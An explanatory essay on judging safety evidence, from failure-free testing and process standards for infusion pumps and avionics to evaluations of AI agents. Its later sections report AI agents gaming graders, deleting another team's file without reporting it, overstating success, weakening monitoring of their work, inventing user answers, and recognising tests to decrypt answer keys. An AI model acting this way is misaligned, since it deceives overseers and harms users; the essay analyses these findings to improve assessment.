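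Words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people interpreted "fair chance" differently and the confusion contributed to the failure. They also give an example that counts against their own position. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers were seriously worried about how the space shuttle's O-ring seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

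Their best argument for numbers is that they help people decide how to divide up work. Standards such as DO-178C require less assurance for less critical software, so somebody has to decide which evidence a developer can leave out. A developer with a month left before a deadline has to choose between more tests and a better specification. The figures used for these decisions don't have to be accurate, as long as they put the options in roughly the right order. In the testing example, the weak point was the oracle. Requiring an easily testable specification before testing began would nearly halve the chance that faulty software passed, according to a recalculation from the printed inputs.

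Bloomfield and Rushby also borrow a formula from guidance for nuclear power plants, which includes the possibility that the safety case is wrong:

overall risk = P(the case is right) × risk if it is right + P(the case is wrong) × risk if it is wrong

Suppose a pump seriously harms one patient in a million each year if its safety case is right, and one in a thousand if it is wrong. With 99% confidence in the case, the overall risk is about 11 in a million, and ten of those 11 come from the possibility that the case is wrong. Improving the design to lower the one-in-a-million figure would barely help, while evidence good enough to justify 99.9% confidence would cut the risk to about two in a million. The manufacturer can act on this without trusting the 99% figure, because the possibility that the case is wrong contributes most of the risk at any confidence below about 99.9%.

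## Failure-free testing, compliance and expert judgement as evidence

The same test report can be good evidence for one claim and almost worthless for another. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, conclude that we can judge whether evidence is sufficient only against a specific claim. They suggest asking whether that type of evidence could support the claim, whether this item does, and whether it was produced in a trustworthy way. A fault tree, for example, can never show that engineers have found all the hazards, because an analyst has to choose a hazard before drawing the tree. A code review could show that a program contains few errors, but not if the reviewers read the wrong version.

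Developers of critical software often rely on a long run without failures, compliance with a standard, or expert opinion. Engineers have argued for decades about how much each shows, and much of the disagreement is about which claim the evidence is supposed to support.

### What failure-free hours show

*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* explains why engineers give software a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. A fault may remain in a program permanently, but it causes a failure only when certain inputs arrive, and nobody knows when that will next happen.

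Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing in each hour, and what happens in one hour doesn't affect the next. The chance of n hours without a failure is then

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

A system with failure rate p has a 5% chance of getting through a test of length n without failing when pn is about 3. If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance would be less than 5%. When a system passes such a test, engineers therefore say, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is no higher than 3/n.

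The same rule applies to doses from an infusion pump. After 400 accurate doses in a row, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 3/400, or about one bad dose in 133. The tests are good evidence that the pump gets fewer than one dose in 100 wrong, but it would take about 30,000 accurate doses to show with the same confidence that it gets fewer than one in 10,000 wrong.

For the most critical aircraft systems, regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which implies a failure rate of no more than about one in a billion per hour. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system running continuously, or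 340 years for 1,000 copies.

Failure-free testing can also be used to estimate how long a system is likely to keep working. If an assessor starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after n hours without a failure, the chance of another m failure-free hours is about n/(n + m). The chance of another n hours is therefore about 50%, and the chance of another 10n is about 9%.

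Treating every value of p as equally likely is a very pessimistic starting point, though people often describe it as having no prior knowledge. It means being 99% sure that the software fails more often than once per 100 hours on average. Nobody would install flight software they believed was that unreliable. By the time engineers run these tests, they have usually reviewed the design, analysed the code and fixed the faults they found, and the calculation ignores all of this work.

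### Adding prior confidence that there are no faults

Conservative Bayesian Inference includes some of that knowledge without assuming more than the assessor knows. The assessor states a probability P that the software has no faults that could make it violate its safety requirements in its intended use. Software that is fault-free in this sense never fails dangerously, however long it runs.

An assessor would usually also have to say how likely each possible failure rate is if the software does have faults. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, avoid this by using whichever failure rate gives the most pessimistic prediction. If q is the chance of failure per hour in faulty software, then after n hours without a failure the chance of another m is

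[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

The worst value of q is somewhere between 0 and 1, because faulty software with q close to 1 would almost certainly have failed the tests already, and with q close to 0 it will hardly ever fail. With P at 90% and m equal to n, faulty software with the worst q would get through n hours without failing about 49% of the time. Surviving the tests then lowers the probability of faults from 10% to about 5%. Faulty software would fail in the next n hours about half the time, so the chance of a failure is about 2.6%.

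For other cases, the formula gives these minimum chances of further operation without a failure. The column that treats every value as equally likely gives an ordinary prediction, not a worst case.

| Further operation | Every value of p equally likely | 50% sure of no faults | 90% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of n | 91% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| n | 50% | 83% | 97.4% | 98.7% |
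| 10n | 9% | 60% | 93% | 96% |
| Forever | 0% | 50% | 90% | 95% |

The tests are the same in every column, but the chance of another n failure-free hours ranges from 50% to nearly 99%, depending on what the assessor believed before testing. Two assessors can therefore agree about every hour in a test log and disagree about whether to approve the system. Because their prior beliefs about the software matter as much as the log, they should state those beliefs next to the test results.

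Bloomfield and Rushby use this method to explain how regulators can approve aircraft without billions of hours of testing. They say that, with 95% prior confidence that there are no faults, n hours without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. This is right, but most of the 96% in the table comes from the prior confidence. Testing adds more confidence about the near future. Without it, a 5% chance of faults could mean a 5% chance of failing almost immediately. After n hours without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next n/10 hours falls to about 0.2%.

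This suits aviation, because at the start regulators need assurance only for a few aircraft over the first few months. If those flights go well, they become evidence about a larger fleet over a longer period. Bloomfield and Rushby think 10,000 hours of testing might be enough to begin with. A failure rate of one in a billion then doesn't have to be shown in advance, but the first passengers are relying mostly on the 95%.

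A high probability of no faults isn't enough by itself. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that 90% confidence that avionics software has no catastrophic faults would meet the regulators' wording. Few people would accept this if, in the other 10% of cases, the software failed on one flight in 100.

### How conservative to be

Pessimistic initial assumptions can lead to an optimistic conclusion. For example, an assessor who assumes that faulty software fails nearly every time will conclude from a few successful tests that the software must be perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore choose worst-case assumptions for a specific prediction and set of test results, and warn against reusing them for others.

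Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much the choice of starting belief can matter. They consider software that acts on demand, like a reactor's shutdown system, and the claim that it has about a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands. If every probability of failure is equally likely beforehand, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough to support the claim. If they keep only how likely that starting belief makes each of three ranges of failure probability, and assume the worst within each range, the number rises to 46,861.

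Salako and Muhammad also consider what to do after a failure. Developers might want to fix the fault and restart the count. A more cautious assessor counts the failure and assumes that the fix made no difference. With one failure, the total rises from 4,602 to 9,229 under the first method, and from 46,861 to 52,320 under the second. If the assessor's three ranges are too coarse, a single failure means that no number of later successes can support the claim. They defend this result as showing how little the assessor was entitled to believe at the start.

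### When more clean tests should lower confidence

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use, that their results are independent, and that somebody would notice a failure. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examine what happens when an assessor has some doubt about independence.

In one example, an assessor begins 75% confident that software fails on no more than one demand in 100,000, and has to show that it fails on no more than one in 10,000. As tests succeed, confidence in the claim rises. But if the assessor also gives some probability to the test results being positively correlated, further successes eventually lower this confidence.

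A very long run of successful tests may mean that the software is excellent, but it may also mean that the tests are too easy or that the test oracle is missing failures. After enough successes, even an assessor who thought the software was good should wonder whether the tests would reveal a failure.

The effect is milder if the software might be perfect. Salako and Zhao consider a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70% sure has no faults. In this case, more successful tests never lower confidence, but they can't raise it above a limit. If the assessor gives positive correlation a 10% chance, Salako and Zhao's formula puts that limit at about 87.5%. The assessor would then learn more from checking the oracle than from running another million tests.

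For self-driving cars, Salako and Zhao find that a few isolated failures can eventually support more confidence than none. Their example compares a fleet with human drivers, who have about one fatal event per 100 million miles. If the fleet has no failures, its miles may all have turned out the same way for a shared reason. A mixture of many successes and a few scattered failures rules that out. However, each failure greatly increases the distance the fleet has to drive, and consecutive failures increase it further.

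Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster computers had made it possible to run enormous numbers of simulated tests. The number of tests was therefore less often the limit, and doubts about the equipment and the oracle became more important.

### Does following a standard make software safe?

How we interpret test results depends heavily on prior confidence in the software, which for most critical software comes from the way it was developed. Bertolino and Strigini describe two extreme positions on what a reliability claim needs: statistics from realistic tests or real operation (the "statistical" position), or convincing signs that the software has no defects (the "perfectionist" position).

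Standards mostly require evidence of compliance, then attach a claim about failure rates to it. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels, each with recommended development practices and a limit on how often the system may fail. At level 4, the highest, a system that acts on demand may fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. The standard also recommends statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it has an annex on how many failure-free demands or hours existing software needs, but the annex is only informative, so following it is optional.

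Strigini and Povyakalo see no scientific basis for claiming that a given set of precautions will bring the failure rate below a given figure. Even a reliable count of the remaining faults wouldn't provide one, because one fault may cause a failure daily and another once a century. Littlewood and Strigini call it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still hadn't agreed on what meeting one of its levels shows. They also complain that nobody collects data on whether the recommended practices work, such as how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

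John McDermid of the University of York made the same complaint in the title of a 2001 paper, *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* The US National Research Council took a similar view in its 2007 report *Software for Dependable Systems: Sufficient Evidence?* The Council wanted developers to state explicitly what they claimed about their software and to produce evidence for those claims. It did not accept a good process as a substitute.

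### What process evidence can support

McDermid and two colleagues had an alternative. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, put evidence about the product first and divide evidence by what it does in the argument:

- **Direct evidence** shows that the software meets a safety goal. An analysis of the longest time a program can take is direct evidence that it will respond in time.
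- **Backing evidence** shows that the direct evidence is sound, for instance that competent people analysed the version that the customer will receive.
- **Reinforcement evidence** helps extend direct evidence to a more demanding goal. Their example is the service history of current systems.

Most of what a process standard requires would count as backing. For the infusion pump, records of the testers' training make the dosing results more believable, but without those results they would be almost no evidence about doses. This classification seems right for a claim about doses, but less obviously right for the claim that the software contains no dangerous faults, because no test directly shows the absence of such faults and a careful process is meant to achieve it.

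Strigini and Povyakalo think process evidence can support this second claim, a probability that the software has no faults (the P in Conservative Bayesian Inference), but not a particular failure rate. Simple products are the best candidates. They suggest arguing either that the same organisation has used the same process to make similar products without faults, or that its checks catch a known, high percentage of faults.

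The 3/n rule applies to products as well as hours. Suppose 60 similar programs, all built to the same standard, have proved to have no dangerous faults. With 95% confidence, no more than about 5% of programs built that way have such faults, so an assessor could start with P at around 95%. But this treats the new program as one more of the same kind, which is doubtful if it is larger or does something new. The 60 programs may also contain faults that haven't caused a failure yet. Strigini and Povyakalo answer that a long clean record is at least evidence that any failure rate is very low, and that their worst-case method can use that rate in place of zero.

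### The record of civil aviation

Airliners built under process-based guidelines have flown safely for decades, which is the best reply to the sceptics. Bloomfield and Rushby think aviation's safety record justifies how regulators approve aircraft, and Conservative Bayesian Inference explains how it could. The process gives high prior confidence, tests rule out the worst faults, and experience with the first aircraft justifies flying more of them.

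Littlewood and Strigini were less satisfied. They had summed up the position in DO-178B, the earlier edition of aviation's software guidelines, as requiring a tiny failure probability, admitting that nobody could prove it, and then accepting a method that wasn't good enough. Some readers called this a caricature. Others replied that, by Littlewood and Strigini's own argument, nobody can demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, so the guidelines were right not to require such proof. Littlewood and Strigini would rather say openly how little confidence anyone can have in a system before it enters service, which makes the decision to use it a decision about what risk to accept.

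The record is good evidence that something in civil aviation works, but weaker evidence that the guidelines do, since the industry also has experienced engineers, cautious designs and investigators who study every crash. McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, thinks it infeasible to show that standards reduce accidents, partly because one can't separate their effect from that of skills, management and tools. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, agree that counting faults or failures won't work, because good critical software should have hardly any to count. They propose an experiment to test the theory that links standards to confidence that software is free of faults, and that confidence to predictions about failures.

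McDermid proposes testing the standards themselves. A standard's higher levels should leave less uncertainty than its lower ones, and researchers could check this by writing out the argument for each level. They could start with an expert review, then run an experiment, perhaps with students, and finally use company data. He suspects that some standards, including one for railway software, would fail.

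He also separates uncertainty about whether the requirements are right from uncertainty about whether the software meets them. Civil aviation's record is mostly about the second, but the problem with the 737 MAX's software was in its requirements. An assessor can therefore cite compliance as evidence that software meets its requirements, but needs other evidence that the requirements are safe.

### Scoring the process and its use separately

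Compliance can also fail more simply when a company has an excellent procedure that nobody follows. Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis, has a scoring method to check for this. In *Assessing a Safety Case*, Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2025) score each claim for procedural support (whether the company has specified a process) and implementation support (whether it can show that people applied the process). They assess the status of each item of evidence separately.

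For the pump, the claim might be that testers always use an accurate scale. Here is how it could score, on an invented scale from 0 to 3:

| What the assessor scores | What the assessor finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural support | A written procedure requires a calibration check before every session. | 3 |
| Implementation support | Records show a check before seven of the ten sessions. | 2 |
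| Status of the evidence | The calibration report is still an unsigned draft. | 1 |

The manufacturer can see that it needs to finish the report and find out about three sessions, but doesn't need to rewrite the procedure. An average score of 2 would have hidden this. But a claim could get full marks in every row even if the procedure were unsuitable, for instance if testers checked the scale only with weights much heavier than a dose of insulin. To catch that, someone has to ask whether the process serves its purpose. Schnelle and colleagues intend the results mainly for internal company decisions, and describe the method as a starting point that is not conclusive by itself.

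An outside audit can have the same limit. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited how Waymo manages its safety case. According to Waymo's account in CleanTechnica's *Safety audit of Waymo comes to some surprising findings not* (2025), the auditors reviewed its policies, interviewed staff to check that they applied them, and found that the programme followed an industry best-practice guide and met an international standard. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo follows its policies, but it doesn't show how often the cars crash, which one would judge from the miles they have driven.

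### When an expert's opinion is evidence

Somebody still has to decide, usually by expert judgement, whether a process justifies 95% prior confidence or only 50%. According to the worst-case table, to reach 97% confidence about the same future period, an assessor who starts 50% sure that software has no faults needs ten times as many failure-free hours as one who starts 90% sure.

Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can judge such probabilities well. They argue that people do this well only when they make many predictions and soon find out whether each was right. Weather forecasters and bookmakers get this feedback every day. An expert on critical software sees few products in a career, and hardly any that fail often. The reliable ones fail too rarely for anyone to learn their true failure rates. An engineer who is 95% sure that a shutdown system has no faults may never learn whether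 it has any.

This is a reason to distrust the engineer's figure, but not everything that experts say. A diabetes specialist who says that a dose 5% too large is harmless has probably seen the effects of such errors in many patients, within hours of the dose. If a reviewer reports having traced every calculation of the dose and found no way for it to exceed the limit, a second reviewer could check this. Both statements are evidence for specific claims. An expert who says "I am confident that the pump is safe" is mainly reporting a feeling formed after seeing the evidence, and an assessor would do better to ask for the evidence.

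An assessor who relies on reports of confidence can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the engineer's 95% is based partly on watching the software run for 1,000 hours without a failure. If the assessor uses that 95% as P and then adds the same 1,000 hours as test results, the calculated confidence will be too high. The assessor should ask for the figure before the tests begin, or at least find out what it is based on.

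Hawkins and Kelly distinguish reviews, which depend on a person's judgement and are "subjective and not repeatable", from analyses, which others can repeat and get the same result. In their view, a review can check that designers haven't made certain errors, but can't directly demonstrate that software meets a requirement. They may be too strict about repeatability, since a developer can have several people review the same document independently and compare what they find.

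Researchers can often measure only the agreement between reviewers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes an AI system that helps people assess tenders, a task with no definitive right answer. The developers prepared 200 synthetic tenders, which human-human and human-AI pairs assessed independently under the same protocol. The safety case then relies on the reviewers' consistency rather than their correctness.

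Consistency between assessors matters, since two who reach opposite verdicts on the same pump can't both be right, but it doesn't establish accuracy. Suppose two assessors review the same 100 systems, ten of them unsafe, and both approve all 100. They agree every time and are right 90% of the time, but their approval is no evidence that any particular system is safe, because they would have approved it either way. Judging how strongly an approval supports safety requires knowing how often the assessors reject unsafe systems, which in turn requires knowing which systems are unsafe.

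Putting the judgement into numbers can help people think, but it doesn't avoid the problem. Two reviewers tried using confirmation measures to weigh the evidence in a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that an AI model was incapable of scheming (secretly working against its developers). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the exercise made them examine the evidence from different angles, and recommends it if there is time. The results themselves were "not directly useful". The likelihoods were highly subjective, the items of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing.

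Assessors could get more of the feedback that forecasters get by predicting smaller matters. Before each round of tests on the pump, they could write down how many faults they expect it to find and how likely each requirement is to fail, then compare their predictions with the results. After a few dozen rounds, a manufacturer would know whose judgement to trust on these questions. It still wouldn't know whether the same people could tell a failure rate of one in a million from one in a billion, because it couldn't afford the tests needed to show them when they were wrong.

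## What test results can show about an advanced AI system

The infusion pump's testers could check every dose against a specification, but nobody has written a comparable one for a general-purpose AI model. Its developers train it on vast amounts of text, then on tasks where good results earn a reward, and find out afterwards what it can do. Customers may use it to write software, summarise contracts or answer questions about insulin.

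### No specification and no fixed use

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers develop a critical system such as an autopilot. They first describe the system's surroundings, state what it must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that these deal with the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, build it, verify it against the requirements, and write the assurance case.

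Most of this is difficult to do for AI models. Engineers can't specify or verify a model's workings in the usual way because its behaviour is learned, and they don't know in detail how it produces any particular answer. The earlier steps are difficult because other companies will build the model into products its developer has never seen. A model that sometimes gets sums wrong does no harm in a quiz game, but could kill somebody if a clinic used it to calculate insulin doses. For the same reason, Bloomfield and Rushby note, American regulators certify aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software by itself.

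They complain mainly that AI assurance methods "lack theories that would allow behaviours to be adequately assured". Assurance 2.0 requires a theory that connects what engineers measured to the useful claim they draw from it. AI developers have no comparable theory to connect how a model behaves on a set of test tasks to how it will behave for millions of customers.

This is a fair criticism of most AI evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do), but statistics can supply part of the missing theory. An assessor who draws tasks at random from actual use can estimate how often a model fails without knowing how it works, as long as somebody can recognise a failure. The estimate covers only the uses people have already found, and learning much about rare disasters would take an enormous sample.

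Some developers acknowledge the gap. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading evaluations as scientists read experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. In her example, treated cells contain less of a protein than untreated ones. Researchers might report that the treatment suppresses production of the protein, but the treated cells could instead be breaking it down faster.

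### Seven families of evidence

One response is to list the kinds of evidence that an AI safety case can use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, published in January 2026, names seven families. An assessor might meet them in these forms:

| Family | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Empirical | A model's score on a set of test tasks |
| Mechanistic | Signs inside the model of why it made a choice |
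| Comparative | A finding that a new model cheats less often than the one it replaces |
| Expert-driven | A biologist's opinion on whether an answer would help somebody make a weapon |
| Formal methods | A machine-checked proof about a program |
| Operational or field data | Records of people using the model at work |
| Model-based | A simulation of the service that will include the model |

The researchers expect the families to overlap. For instance, a finding that a new model cheats less than the old one is both comparative and empirical. A developer who has cited only test scores can use the list as a reminder to look for field data or examine the model's internals.

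Knowing what kind of evidence something is doesn't settle whether it is good evidence, because items of the same kind can differ enormously. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools) wrote software. In the public part of the data, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening the monitoring or review of its work without permission, and in 1.8% an agent seriously overstated its success.

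Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* also presents field data, a collection of 3,607 unverified reports that users posted online about agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labelled 6% of them as reward hacking, which means satisfying the checks on a task while violating its purpose. The 6% is a share of complaints, and people rarely post about tasks that went well, so the collection can't show how often agents cheat. But a developer could use it to find a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to test for. Transluce's sample is much better evidence about rates, though both are field data.

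The definition of evidence given with the seven families is stricter than GSN's. An artefact counts only if it establishes trustworthy facts that directly support a claim. Under this definition, an assessor can't tell whether a test score is evidence until someone states which claim it supports and what else must be true for it to support that claim.

### A score of 0.8%

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to publish its safety tests of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%.

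*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

A company that wanted to use Astra might cite the score as evidence that the model will rarely cheat. Written out with the four steps of the NASA procedure, the argument is:

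- X: Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios.
- B1: The scenarios resemble the tasks people will give the model.
- B2: The graders catch cheating when it happens.
- B3: The model behaves alike whether or not somebody is testing it.
- B4: The company will use the version that Gray Swan tested.
- Therefore, likely, Y: GPT-6.2 Astra will rarely cheat in use.

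Nobody can assess the claim that a model "rarely" cheats until "rarely" is defined. If a company gives the model 10,000 tasks a day and the model cheats on 0.8% of them, it cheats 80 times a day. That might be acceptable if each case wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, but not if some cases involve deleting another team's files.

X is also less precise than it looks. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that Astra cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others, or that it cheated very occasionally in many of them. In the first case, the company could find out what was special about that scenario and keep the model away from similar work. In the second, it wouldn't know which tasks to avoid. Faisal also reports wide margins of error. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

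### Whether the scenarios resemble real tasks

Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios, so they are not a random sample of what customers ask for. Even a random sample of 25 tasks could easily miss a kind of task on which the model cheats. If the model always cheated on one kind of task, and one real task in 20 was of that kind, the sample would include none of them about 28% of the time. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, which makes the score for that scenario more reliable but doesn't add new kinds of task.

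Results from other tests suggest that the choice of task matters a lot. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran several models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that three earlier OpenAI models attempted to cheat in between 11% and 14% of those runs. Astra is newer and may simply be better, but the tasks and the definition of cheating also differed. Rogero (2026) notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review of recent findings for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that models which behave well on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions. A customer who gives Astra harder work than Gray Swan did may therefore see more cheating.

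Test results also depend on the instructions a model is given. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions. Under the strictest set, which listed what the models must not do and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more after a warning. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, an earlier test of older models, found that they were sensitive to simple changes in wording and concluded that such evaluations are "noisy and easy to game". Customers will word their instructions in many different ways, often carelessly.

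The scenarios might also differ from real use because customers often run many agents together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that somebody had accepted the teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, and most agents copied even a cheat labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low score for an agent working alone would therefore be poor evidence of how a large team of them would behave.

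The company could best support this belief by running a small trial on its own tasks and reviewing what the agents did. Its engineers would learn more about their own use of the model from 200 such runs than from another 2,000 runs of Gray Swan's scenarios.

### Whether the graders catch cheating

An observed cheating rate of 0.8% equals the true rate only if the graders make no mistakes or their mistakes cancel out. If they never flag an honest run but catch only half of all cheating, the true rate is 1.6%. If they catch only a tenth of it, the true rate is 8%. If they instead catch all cheating but wrongly flag 0.5% of honest runs, the true rate is only about 0.3%.

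*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that people and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating. It builds known ways to cheat into each task, so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This removes most of the doubt about those cheats, but presumably not about any that the designer didn't plan. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives a more optimistic view of AI judges, having found one highly effective in unambiguous cases. The two findings are compatible, because Efroni's warning is likely to apply to ambiguous cases.

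It is hard to tell how accurate a judge is without examples where the answer is already known. Public examples were lacking for realistic tasks, so the evaluation organisation METR published the *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a set of 10,919 labelled records of agents at work. Asking models whether they cheated is no substitute for labelled examples. In experiments by AISI, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

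In one of Transluce's examples, a user ran a planning tool in which the agent was supposed to ask questions and record the answers. The tool was broken, and all sixteen answers came back blank. The agent invented answers and saved them in a file as the user's decisions. The file looked complete, so a grader who read only the file would probably have passed it.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8% on the same test, so the scenarios offer real chances to cheat and Gray Swan's graders notice at least some cheating. A model that cheated often and clumsily would probably get a high score. But Rogero finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, so it is hard to tell from a score of 0.8% alone whether a very capable model seldom cheats or is good at cheating in ways that graders overlook.

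### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a pump on a test bench, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* described runs in which a model was supposed to search the web for obscure facts. In some of them, the model identified which test it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers. Rogero counts two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

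Anthropic's models have since come to recognise tests more often. The company uses tools that examine a model's internal states for signs that it regards a situation as a test. A judge then scores each transcript for whether this affected a choice the model made. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the judge found such an effect in 43% of the transcripts in one audit, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises the company for not estimating how recognition changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

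That estimate matters more than the 43%. Suppose Astra recognised some of Gray Swan's runs as tests and never cheated in those, and that the runs were otherwise alike. All the cheating then came from the runs it didn't recognise, where the rate would be higher than 0.8%:

| Share of runs the model recognised | Rate of cheating in the other runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| 43% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 8% |
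| 99% | 80% |

Recognising tests as often as Mythos 5.2 reportedly does would make little difference, even if the model behaved perfectly whenever it suspected one. It would have to recognise nearly every run as a test to hide a serious problem. This is somewhat reassuring, but the Mythos figure comes from another company's model and a different kind of test. The figure also counts only transcripts where recognition visibly affected a choice. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that recognition may be more common than the company believes.

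More realistic tests would make a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested, though developers would have to keep improving the tests as models improve. Developers could also try to show that recognition doesn't matter by comparing how a model behaves when it believes it is being tested with how it behaves when it doesn't. Transluce avoided the problem by studying sessions in which nobody was testing the agents, but nobody can collect such field data until people use the model.

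### Whether it is the same version

Safety cases in older industries could assume that the system would stay the same until somebody decided to change it. The developer of a pump can check its build records. A company that rents access to an AI model may have no such records because, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out, the supplier can change the model without telling its customers.

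Gray Swan's results show how much versions can differ. Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, released within a week of each other, scored 8.0% and 18.6%. Training methods may explain part of this. AISI, quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, attributes cheating substantially to the techniques used to train a model, "and not just raw capability". A supplier could therefore change how often a model cheats without noticeably changing how well it works.

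The same model can behave differently with other tools, permissions or standing instructions. A company that gives Astra access to its customer database has changed the system, even if the supplier has changed nothing. The company could ask the supplier for a version that won't change and repeat its own trial after every change it makes itself. It would then know when the original score no longer applied, although the score itself would be no more informative.

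### A narrower claim

Of the four beliefs, the one about the version is the easiest for the company to check. The company can also do a good deal about how closely the tests resemble real tasks, but it has to rely on others for most of what it knows about grading and test recognition. Until it has done this work, "likely" is too strong a word for the claim that Astra will rarely cheat in use.

The score is much better evidence for comparing models than for predicting how often one will cheat in use. In tasks like Gray Swan's, Astra gets caught cheating far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Many possible faults in the scenarios or the graders would affect both models, so they are less likely to explain such a large gap. The comparison between Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is less secure because the margins of error are wide and one model might recognise tests more often than the other. A comparison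 may be enough for a company choosing between two suppliers, but a regulator deciding whether any such model may manage a hospital's records needs to know how often the chosen model will cheat there.

### A benchmark that stopped working

Evidence can also lose its value after people begin to rely on it. Developers widely compared models using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with tests that check whether a model has solved each one. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

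A model can score too high if it has already seen a problem, and too low if a faulty test rejects a correct solution. An assessor who knew about both faults, but not the size of their effects, couldn't tell whether a score of 80% overstated or understated the model's ability.

The exposure also changed what a score on these problems meant. A model that solved them before anyone could train on them had shown some programming skill, but a later model with the same score might have remembered the answers. The problems and the scoring were the same, but the unstated assumption that models could not have trained on the problems was no longer true.

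Replacing the benchmark doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Rogero cites the software company Cursor's audit of one model's work on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. An AI auditor judged that 63% of the model's successful solutions came from retrieving a known answer instead of working one out. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also makes faulty items harder for outsiders to find.

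### Proofs that hold within stated bounds

Many of these doubts don't apply to a mathematical proof. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. A separate program checks each step, so accepting the proofs doesn't depend on whether Claude was honest or thought it was being tested.

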